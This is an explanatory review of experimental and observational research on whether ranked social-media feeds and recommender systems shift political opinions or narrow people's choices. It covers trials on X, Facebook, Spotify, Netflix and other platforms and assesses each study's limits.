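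In one published experiment, Kalimeris and colleagues worked with a large video recommender and reduced the ranking of borderline nudity for people who had consistently seen a lot of it. Overall engagement rose by 2 per cent. If the system had been steering these people towards such videos to raise engagement, the change should have lowered it. The result is consistent with a feedback loop that had drifted towards videos that reduced engagement, although the experiment covered only one kind of video and has no direct bearing on political opinions.

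## Do ranked feeds change what people think?

Ranked feeds can change what people think, but the measured effects are small, and several large trials found none. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the feed caused the difference. Some experiments compare a platform's ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Others compare it with a version the researchers have reordered.

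### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. The default, "For you", ranked posts with an algorithm and added some from accounts the user did not follow. The other, "Following", was chronological. Because users could choose their feed, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues were able to run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) without the company's help. They recruited active X users in the United States through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these, 4,965 completed the final survey.

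Before the experiment, 3,759 of these people had used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers switched the algorithm off for about half of the first group and on for about half of the second, so they could measure the effect of each change separately.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
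|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Express anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people more conservative on all three political measures. Gauthier and colleagues also combined every question about policy and current news into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, this shift would move someone from the middle of the population to a position more conservative than 55 per cent of it. If the algorithm had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about four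 times in a thousand.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved by only 0.02 standard deviations, and in the conservative direction. This part of the experiment had three times as many participants, enough to rule out a shift back of 0.12 standard deviations. Neither switch changed people's partisanship or their affective polarisation, the gap between their warmth toward their own political side and toward the other. The shift in opinions after switching the algorithm on seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

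### Why switching it off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute their findings to the algorithm changing whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would have seen in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. The algorithm also cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent and raised the share from political activists from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent.

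People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and they would still see those activists' posts if they returned to the chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, conservative accounts supplied 60 per cent more of the posts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect, because people didn't unfollow the accounts they had found through it.

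The table fits this explanation. By the end, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. But people's original feeds were not randomly assigned. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out less visible differences. For example, people who like to be in control might both choose the chronological feed and react differently when they lose it.

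Following a new account is like Freitas-Groff's example of discovering a YouTube channel. The participants' views on Ukraine also changed, which goes further than that example. But they had read different things about Ukraine, so the experiment does not meet his stricter standard of a change that goes beyond new information.

The experiment supports the first link, that feeds change opinions, but not the third, that a system changes people because this makes them more predictable. The ranking formula that X had published a few months earlier was myopic, meaning it did not account for how posts would change users' later behaviour. The direction of the shift depends on what X's algorithm favoured in 2023. On a platform that promoted both sides equally, the average opinion might not move.

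### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of outside academics ran several trials that greatly changed people's feeds but barely changed their attitudes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial closest to the X experiment, which gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Iyer (2023) summarises the results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. But they did not differ significantly from the control group in affective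 polarisation, views on issues, knowledge of the election or turnout.

Another trial removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. According to Scimex, a science news service, this cut the share of political news by more than half and the amount of content from untrustworthy sources by 31 per cent. Participants knew less about the news as a result, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

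Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the echo chamber idea in a trial with 23,377 participants, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For about half of the participants, the researchers lowered the ranking of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the participant's political leaning. These sources then supplied 36.2 per cent of what those participants saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. On a typical day, they saw 92 like-minded posts, compared with 143 in the control group.

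Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of their eight measures of political attitudes. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure, so they would probably have detected a shift as large as the one on X. The treatment unexpectedly made people more likely to engage with the like-minded posts that still reached them, which suggests that they wanted more of this material than the altered feed supplied.

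### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Critics of the chronological-feed trial argue that its control group did not see Facebook's normal feed. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Bagchi's team estimated the effect of the changes from a different set of Meta's data, and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with the trial.

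The emergency changes could explain a good part of the original result, but probably not all of it. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes reduced that share by 24 per cent, it would still have been about 22 per cent lower without them. This is a rough calculation, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the dates don't match exactly.

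The public knows little about what most of the changes did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) discusses a leaked memo that describes 12 of them. Jackson worked on the congressional investigation of the attack on the Capitol. Some of the changes reduced a post's reach in proportion to the estimated probability that it contained hate speech or incitement. Others demoted news publishers that Facebook rated low-quality. Meta withdrew several at the end of November or in early December, so the control group's feed probably changed again before the trial ended. Jackson reports that the researchers who ran the trial stand by their results.

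The dispute matters more for claims about misinformation than for claims about opinions. Regardless of the emergency changes, two groups had very different feeds for three months and ended up with similar attitudes. But the trial doesn't show what Facebook's ordinary algorithm does to opinions, because the control group may not have been using it. This problem is milder for the like-minded trial, which ran on the same dates, because both of its groups had algorithmic feeds and the emergency changes presumably affected them equally.

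### Reranking hostile posts

Researchers can also reorder a feed inside the user's browser, without the platform's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic expression, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party, and flagged posts that contained at least four.

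The trial lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group. Participants then rated their warmth toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who had seen fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation.

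This is good evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile, but the size of the effect is uncertain. For the group that saw fewer such posts, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The final survey came the day after the trial ended, so it can't show how long the effect lasted.

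The X algorithm did not change affective polarisation in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, possibly because it promotes many things besides hostility, including a lot of entertainment. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, though, tweets selected by an engagement-based algorithm made readers feel worse about their political opponents in the moment than tweets from a chronological feed did.

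### Two larger trials from the 2024 election

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the longest trial of this kind. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for six months around the 2024 US election. Its 9,386 participants included a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. One alternative favoured compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

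Across all five alternatives, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, similar to Piccardi and colleagues' result. The two alternatives described above had the largest effects, at 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. People's empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

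An effect this small could be due to chance. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and the result passed only the usual one-in-twenty threshold for statistical significance. If the new rankings had done nothing, and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the ten would still have passed that threshold about 40 per cent of the time. All five estimates pointed in the same direction, which favours a real effect, but they shared a control group and so were not fully independent. The trial may also have underestimated the effect, since it could not alter people's feeds on their phones.

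If the effect is real, it suggests that a different ranking could leave people slightly less polarised than the platforms' own rankings do. The trial did not test whether the platforms' rankings polarise people compared with no ranking at all, because the control group used those rankings and no group had a chronological feed.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) did include a chronological feed. The researchers built three feeds for the social network Bluesky and randomly assigned 2,000 users to them for eight weeks around the same election. The first ranked posts by expected engagement, the second was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users. After the election, users of the engagement-based feed saw 57.3 per cent more political posts than users of the chronological one, according to Kellogg Insight's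 *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*.

The engagement-based feed mainly changed what people believed about one another. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. It makes sense that people who see an unrepresentative sample of posts misjudge everyone else, and they can do so without changing their own political views.

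### Short sessions and laboratory experiments

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found that slanted recommendations had large effects on what people watched and almost none on their opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos. Two of the four recommendations had the same political slant as the previous video in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version.

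Conservatives with slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives with balanced ones. Liberals with slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 6 points more often. People clicking at random would have shifted by about 12 points in the direction of their first video, so the change in the recommendations is enough to explain these differences. Political attitudes mostly stayed the same, except for two shifts in one study, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of increasingly extreme videos and also found no substantial effect on attitudes.

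The slanted recommendations changed what people watched only slightly, which makes these null results less surprising. Each participant made at most four choices, so a shift of 6 to 12 percentage points is about a quarter to half of a video. The videos themselves could persuade people, since moderates' attitudes did respond to whether the researchers had started them on a liberal or a conservative video. Liu and colleagues emphasise that a session averaging 23 minutes cannot rule out effects from years of viewing, or effects on a small number of susceptible people.

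*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026) reports clearer effects on beliefs, from a laboratory experiment with 1,500 participants. The experiment compared several ways of sampling and ranking posts, using collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the reactions of similar people. Personalised ranking by engagement selected posts that participants viewed favourably, but it also led them to form more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method in the experiment. The researchers controlled what participants saw, so there were fewer competing influences than in ordinary life, where a feed is one source of information among many.

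Recommendations can also influence how people judge something they have just watched. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after viewing, and their ratings shifted towards the one the recommender system displayed, an anchoring effect. The shift grew in proportion to how far the researchers had altered the displayed rating, and it depended on how reliable participants thought the system was.

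Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a programme three stars, but the system displays a prediction of four and she gives it 3.4 (invented numbers). The system's error falls from 1 star to 0.6. If it had displayed two stars, she might have given 2.6, and the error would have fallen by the same amount. As with Shmueli and Tafti's drivers, the prediction partly caused the behaviour that made it more accurate. Her ratings would be no easier to predict than before if the system kept its predictions hidden.

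### Why the results differ

Longer trials did not find larger effects, so the short duration of some experiments does not explain much of the disagreement.

| Trial | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | More slanted video recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Almost none |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party |
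| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Less like-minded content | 3 months | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | 0.027 standard deviations less affective polarisation |

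However, none of these trials can measure the effects of a decade of use. Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short.

Prior exposure is a better explanation for the Meta results. The participants already used Facebook or Instagram, so the algorithm had time to influence their opinions and the accounts they followed before the trial began. Replacing it with a chronological feed is the same kind of change that had no effect among X users. The other Meta trials also removed or reduced content, such as reshares, like-minded posts or, in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, political advertisements. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that an increase might have had a larger effect.

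Two findings count against this explanation. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, although even the newest participants had used it before the trial. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, removing hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding them. Perhaps dislike of the other party fades unless something keeps provoking it, whereas an opinion about the war in Ukraine tends to last, but no trial has tested this.

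Another likely reason is that people see much less politics on Facebook than on X. Political content made up about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, compared with about half of the posts recorded in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. Nyhan and colleagues removed about 51 like-minded posts a day from the average participant's feed. If 7 per cent of those were political, that is only three or four a day. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds contained a reasonable amount of politics. Their participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were hostile enough to be flagged, and the extension removed about nine in ten of those. The Facebook trial therefore probably removed far fewer of the posts most likely to affect people's politics, even though it removed more posts overall.

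The result also depends on which opinions an experiment measures. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on views about current events, such as the Trump investigations, but none on partisanship or affective polarisation, which they suggest are more rigid. If so, an experiment that measures only party loyalty and feelings toward opponents could miss a change in what people think about the news.

### Effects on what gets posted

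All these trials compare individuals who use the same platform, so they miss any effect the algorithm has on everyone. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking rewards some messages and that posters learn from this what will spread. Over time, this changes the posts available to every user, including those with a chronological feed.

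Suppose a politician finds that a ranked feed shows angry posts to five times as many people as calm ones, and starts writing only angry posts. If researchers then switch 10,000 of her followers to a chronological feed, those followers and the control group will both see angry posts from her. The trial might find no difference between the groups even if the ranked feed had made both angrier. To detect the effect, researchers would have to compare whole platforms or communities with different feeds, so that the people who post faced different incentives too.

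The same problem arises with ordinary users. Iyer notes that people in the chronological-feed trial still saw posts by friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. If an algorithm leads someone to share more partisan articles, her friends will see some of them whichever feed they have.

Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because people who post would adapt. That seems plausible, but they might also find new ways to provoke readers without being penalised by the ranking. The trials don't show how large this effect would be or whether it would reduce polarisation or increase it. Clementson's argument therefore explains how small effects on individuals could coexist with a large effect on society, but it doesn't establish that the large effect exists.

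### Changed opinions are not necessarily more predictable

None of these trials tested whether people became more predictable, and a shift in opinion does not imply that they did. In the X experiment, 19.6 per cent of people who stayed on the chronological feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 25.2 per cent of those who switched the algorithm on. A forecaster who knew nothing else about them and guessed that each person did not hold this view would be right 80.4 per cent of the time for the first group and 74.8 per cent for the second. The entropy of the answer rises from 0.71 to 0.81 bits, so by this measure the second group's opinions were harder to predict.

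A forecaster who also knew each person's party might reach the opposite conclusion. The effect seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Republicans' answers became easier to guess if they moved towards a view that most of them already held, while independents' answers became harder to guess if they moved from near-unanimous rejection of that view towards an even split. The published averages don't show which effect was larger, and neither calculation measures whether a person's next click became easier to predict.

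Of these trials, Nyhan and colleagues' came closest to measuring predictability. They measured whether people's positions on issues were consistent with their ideology, a form of belief constraint, and found that reducing like-minded content had no detectable effect on this consistency. This is only weak evidence against the second link for opinions on Facebook, because the trial did not test whether years of seeing like-minded content had already made people more consistent.

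## Do recommendations make people's choices narrower or easier to forecast?

Recommendations narrow people's choices on some services and broaden them on others, and there is hardly any direct evidence on whether they make people easier to forecast. Most researchers measure diversity, meaning how many kinds of item a person chooses and how evenly she spreads her choices among them, rather than predictability. A man who watches a western every Monday, a comedy every Tuesday and other genres on fixed days has varied tastes, but anyone who knows his routine can predict the genre every time. Narrow tastes can also be hard to predict. If a woman watches only true crime but picks at random from 500 programmes, any guess about her next one has a 0.2 per cent chance of being right.

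Someone who starts choosing fewer kinds of item usually becomes easier to predict in one respect, because a forecaster can guess the kind correctly more often. Evidence of narrowing therefore gives some support to Russell's second link, that changes in people make their behaviour easier to forecast, but only if the people have changed and not just the items on offer.

### People already choose what they like

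Platform records are hard to interpret because recommender systems show people what they already like. If football makes up most of a woman's feed and most of her viewing, the feed may have made her a football fan, or she may already have been one and the system recommended football because she watched it.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much this matters on Netflix. They compared the chance that someone watches a title when Netflix recommends it to her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51 per cent of the gap was because the people who got the recommendation were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42 per cent was because they responded more strongly to the recommendation than an average user would. The remaining 7 per cent was the effect the recommendation would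 have had on an average user. Crediting the whole gap to the recommendation would therefore make its effect look about twice as large as it was.

These figures come from a statistical model of viewers' choices. To check the model, Zielnicki and colleagues ran an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, Netflix showed each group more titles of one kind, such as series rather than films, and fewer of the others. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with their actual choices.

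Most studies of platform records have no such check. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies and classed a study as observational if it treats everyone as subject to the same recommendation system. They warn that it is hard to establish cause and effect from observational studies.

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues studied records from MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (Rystrøm, 2023) reports that they found the films users saw became slightly less diverse over time, but that the decline was smaller among people who followed the recommendations than among those who didn't. This suggests that people's tastes narrow even without much influence from an algorithm. But users chose whether to follow the recommendations, and those who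 did may have been more adventurous from the start. MovieLens is also non-commercial, so its operators have less to gain from steering users.

On Spotify, by contrast, people listened to a wider range of music when they chose it themselves than when an algorithm did, according to an analysis by Anderson and colleagues summarised in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020). Users whose listening became more diverse over time had shifted away from algorithmic listening. The algorithm may have been limiting the range of music they heard, or they may have become curious about new music and started searching for it.

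Anderson and colleagues also found that people with more diverse listening were less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to become paying subscribers. If diversity causes people to stay, a recommender optimised for long-term retention would do better by broadening their tastes, which would usually make them harder to predict. The records cannot establish that diversity is the cause, since people who love music might listen widely and subscribe whatever Spotify recommends.

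New users of short-video apps also seem to watch increasingly similar videos over time. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* describes a study that found this pattern after following new users of a large platform for a year. More accurate personalisation did not necessarily make the narrowing worse, and users' own narrow preferences were important.

### Barrier-to-Exit on Amazon

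Rystrøm tested a hypothesis, taken from Zuboff and close to Russell's, that companies make their customers easier to predict, and so more profitable, by making it harder for them to change their preferences. He used Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) introduced in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*. This measure is meant to capture how much effort people must make to show a recommender system that their tastes have changed.

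The calculation starts with a score for each category of book in each period:

score = sum over the books she rated of (relevance to the category × stars)

Relevance runs from 0 to 1. If a reader gives five stars to a book with a relevance of 0.8 to thrillers, and four stars to one with a relevance of 0.5, her score for thrillers is 4 + 2 = 6. Rystrøm sets thresholds two standard deviations above and below her recent average, and counts her preference as changed when her score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. Her Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of her scores in between. It is 15 if she spends three periods between the thresholds, with scores of 6, 5 and 4, but only 6 if she spends a single period there with a score of 6.

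Rystrøm calculated Barrier-to-Exit using about 51 million Amazon book ratings by some 15 million people between 1998 and 2018. Just over 50,000 of those people had rated enough books, and changed their preferences clearly enough, for him to calculate it. After adjusting for how many ratings each person gave during the change and for differences between people and categories, he found that the barrier rose by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over twenty years.

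This result is weak evidence that Amazon's recommendations caused the change, and Rystrøm concludes that he has no "smoking gun". The study has no comparison group, and much else about Amazon and its customers changed in those twenty years. Because the measure adds up stars, it would rise if reviewers became more generous, and adjusting for the number of ratings would not correct for that. The long-term trend is also uncertain because the early years have few observations. Amazon's system probably learns mainly from what people buy and browse, whereas Rystrøm had only their public ratings.

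The sample is also a problem because it excludes people who never leave a category and people who rarely post ratings. Someone who has read only thrillers for twenty years has no Barrier-to-Exit value, although she would be the clearest case of a customer who is stuck. Rystrøm's results therefore describe very active reviewers who changed their minds.

A higher barrier would not necessarily make a reader more predictable either. She might take longer to give up thrillers but choose among them more erratically than before. Rakova and Chowdhury acknowledge that a full analysis would require knowing what the same person would have done in other circumstances.

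### What a staggered launch or an outage could add

In a natural experiment, something other than people's tastes determines which feed they get. Suppose a video app introduces personalised recommendations in one city in March and in another in September, because its engineers can't launch everywhere at once. Researchers measure the entropy of people's choices, which is lower when the choices are more regular.

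| City | Entropy before March | Entropy in June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised feed from March | 2.0 bits | 1.7 bits | −0.3 |
| Personalised feed from September | 2.1 bits | 2.0 bits | −0.1 |

Choices became more regular in both cities, perhaps because a popular series was running. If the series affected both cities equally, the personalised feed accounts for the remaining fall of 0.2 bits. Differences in how much people like football no longer matter, because the comparison is between changes over time and football fans did not decide where the launch began. The comparison fails if the company started with the city where it expected the strongest response. It is also less accurate if people in the two cities influence one another, a problem Pappalardo and colleagues raise for all controlled studies of recommenders.

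The fall might still come from a narrower range of videos, with people's tastes unchanged. An outage could help to settle this, for example if a fault in July replaced everyone's feed with the same list of popular videos for a day. If people's choices from that list were still more regular in the first city than in the second, after allowing for the small difference between the cities before March, the personalised feed had probably changed the people themselves. If the difference disappeared, the feed had mainly changed which videos they were offered. A single day gives few choices per person, so researchers would need a great many users. They would also have to check that the same sorts of people kept using the app during the fault.

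The outage is informative only because the launch had already split people into two groups. If everyone had the same feed before an outage, researchers can only compare behaviour before and after it, which Pappalardo and colleagues would class as observational. Published studies that apply either method to predictability are hard to find, and the best causal evidence on narrowing comes from experiments that companies ran deliberately.

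### Podcasts on Spotify

Holtz and colleagues analysed an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries, none of whom had streamed a podcast on the service before. For two weeks in 2019, each saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's musical history and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their own age group, gender and country.

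Personalisation increased the number of podcasts streamed per user by 29 per cent. Among people who streamed at least one, the entropy of their choices across Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.5 per cent lower in the personalised group, but diversity across the whole group was 6 per cent higher. Individuals kept to fewer categories but differed more from one another. Personalisation therefore probably made a person's choices harder to predict from age, gender and country alone, but may have made them easier to predict from that person's earlier choices.

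This experiment comes closer than any other large randomised experiment to testing Russell's second link, because it measured the entropy of people's choices. But average entropy may have fallen without anyone's choices narrowing. Personalisation led more people to try podcasts, and these new listeners streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each on average. Someone who streams a single podcast from one category has an entropy of zero. As an invented example, suppose 100 listeners have an average entropy of 0.5, and personalisation brings in another 25 whose average is 0.2. The overall average falls by 12 per cent to 0.44, although the original listeners' choices have not changed.

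Holtz and colleagues recognise this problem and say the entropy result is not causal. When they included everyone, counting people who streamed nothing as having zero entropy, the personalised group's average entropy was higher. That average isn't a good measure of narrowing either, because someone who starts listening to podcasts will usually raise it.

The two groups also chose from different podcasts, with no fixed set offered to both. A jazz fan shown ten music podcasts has little chance to show an interest in true crime. Personalisation did seem to affect what people streamed from parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, which suggests that its effect went beyond the ten podcasts on display. But someone who has just discovered a podcast can return to it through the search page without any deeper change in her interests.

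Other experiments have found effects in different directions. Holtz and colleagues report that Claussen and colleagues found personalisation made people's choices less diverse, including in sections of a website that were not personalised. Lee and Hosanagar found that recommendations left individuals' choices about as diverse as before, or slightly more so, but reduced diversity across all customers. Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to differences in algorithms, services and measures of diversity.

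### A newer algorithm on Netflix

Improvements to Netflix's recommender system have made viewing slightly more varied. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender system as it stood at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it.

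The researchers, who all worked for Netflix, measured concentration by squaring each title's share of viewing and adding up the results. If four titles each have a quarter of the viewing, the index is 0.25. If one has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, it is 0.52. The improvements lowered this index by 5.7 per cent for the titles Netflix recommended and by 1.2 per cent for the titles people played. Viewing moved from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little change for obscure ones.

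This index describes the catalogue as a whole, so it could fall even if each person watched a narrower range. The number of different titles per person is more informative, and it rose by 1.2 per cent. Total plays, which include every episode of a series, rose by only 0.6 per cent, so people were trying slightly more titles, not just watching more of the same ones. But Aridor and colleagues did not measure how varied those titles were, and three new crime dramas would count as three different titles.

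The researchers scored each play by the position of its row on the home page, with 1 for the first row, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. The average score rose by 0.1 per cent, which means that the titles people chose appeared slightly nearer the top. This could mean that viewers became more predictable, but a better algorithm would have the same effect even if viewers had not changed. People may also choose a title partly because it is near the top.

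Zielnicki and colleagues used their model to compare Netflix's current system with simpler ones. The table shows the changes they predict if Netflix switched to a simpler system. Engagement here means the chance that someone watches anything on a given day.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Titles chosen at random | −16% | −2.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
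| Matrix factorisation, an older way of personalising | −4% | +37.5% |

According to these calculations, Netflix's current system spreads viewing over the catalogue almost as widely as random recommendations would. The calculations, like the concentration index in the experiment, don't show whether each viewer's own choices are broad or narrow. They are also predictions from a model, not results from the eight experimental groups.

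The Netflix and Spotify results may not contradict each other. The Spotify experiment compared personalised recommendations with popular ones, whereas the Netflix study by Aridor and colleagues compared a very good personalised system with a slightly better one. We can't learn from either study what happens to someone who spends years with personalised recommendations instead of none.

Recommendations can also change choices by giving people information. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports an experiment on MovieLens in which recommendations led people to watch more of the recommended films than exposure alone could explain. A viewer who takes a recommendation as a sign that she will enjoy a film may watch it even though her tastes haven't changed.

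### A bedtime reminder that kept people awake

A person's behaviour can also change for weeks because the system has learned something about her. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m., stopping for each user once they had received one. About 18 per cent of these users had a reminder in their feeds, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

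The campaign increased use, the opposite of what the platform intended. In the sample of 200,000 users that Luo and colleagues analysed, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign. Use remained higher for several weeks after the promotion stopped.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The reminders supplied the missing evidence, and the system then recommended more celebrity material. This seems more likely than a lasting change in taste, since the promotion gave each user at most one video, generally under thirty seconds long.

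The experiment mainly measured how long people used the app, so it doesn't test whether they became more predictable. But it shows how easily learning could be mistaken for steering. A researcher who looked only at users' records from before and after the campaign might conclude that the platform had changed their tastes.

### Learning about aliens

Laboratory experiments can avoid the problem of existing tastes by giving people something unfamiliar. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner asked people to learn to distinguish categories of fictional aliens. Their algorithm kept a profile of how likely each person was to look at each feature, and used it to personalise what that person saw. Because the aliens were new to everyone, any bias had to develop during the experiment.

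People who learned in a personalised environment looked at a narrower selection of features and formed inaccurate ideas of the categories, according to a passage from the paper quoted in The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms*. They were also too confident in their answers. In a conference abstract on this research, Bahg, Day and Galdo say the overconfidence is explained in important part by how often people saw each category. They suggest learners may assume the features they haven't looked at resemble the ones they have.

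The experiment supports the idea that personalisation can narrow what people explore, and it suggests why they might not notice. It is weaker evidence about predictability. ScienceBlog's *Recommendation Algorithms Change How You Learn, Not Just What You See* reports that people's mistakes were systematic, as if they had worked out neat but false theories of the aliens. A forecaster who knew someone's false theory could predict her mistakes, but someone who had learned the categories correctly would be just as easy to predict, because she would always give the right answer. An experiment on alien features also cannot establish how much a feed narrows the interests of an adult who already knows what she likes.

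### Audits of what feeds offer

Audits examine what a recommender system shows to different accounts. Many use sock puppets, which are fake accounts that researchers run. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues explain that sock puppets are cheaper and easier to control than volunteers, but usually follow simple, unrealistic scripts. They therefore had a language model operate 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the November 2024 US presidential election. Each account had one of 14 characters, with a fixed age, background and political outlook, and the model decided which posts that character would like or ignore.

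X's ranked feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed. The ranking increased the share of right-leaning posts for both left- and right-leaning characters, and reduced the share of left-leaning posts for right-leaning characters. The researchers also changed the age, gender or location that X could see while keeping the character's behaviour the same. This made little difference on average, but it changed some characters' feeds, not always in the same direction.

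This is a good test of X's algorithm because the characters are fixed, so researchers can be sure that differences between feeds don't come from differences in how the accounts behave. But it can't test Russell's first two links, because the characters' opinions can't change. Even after a month of angry posts, their choices will be exactly as predictable as before.

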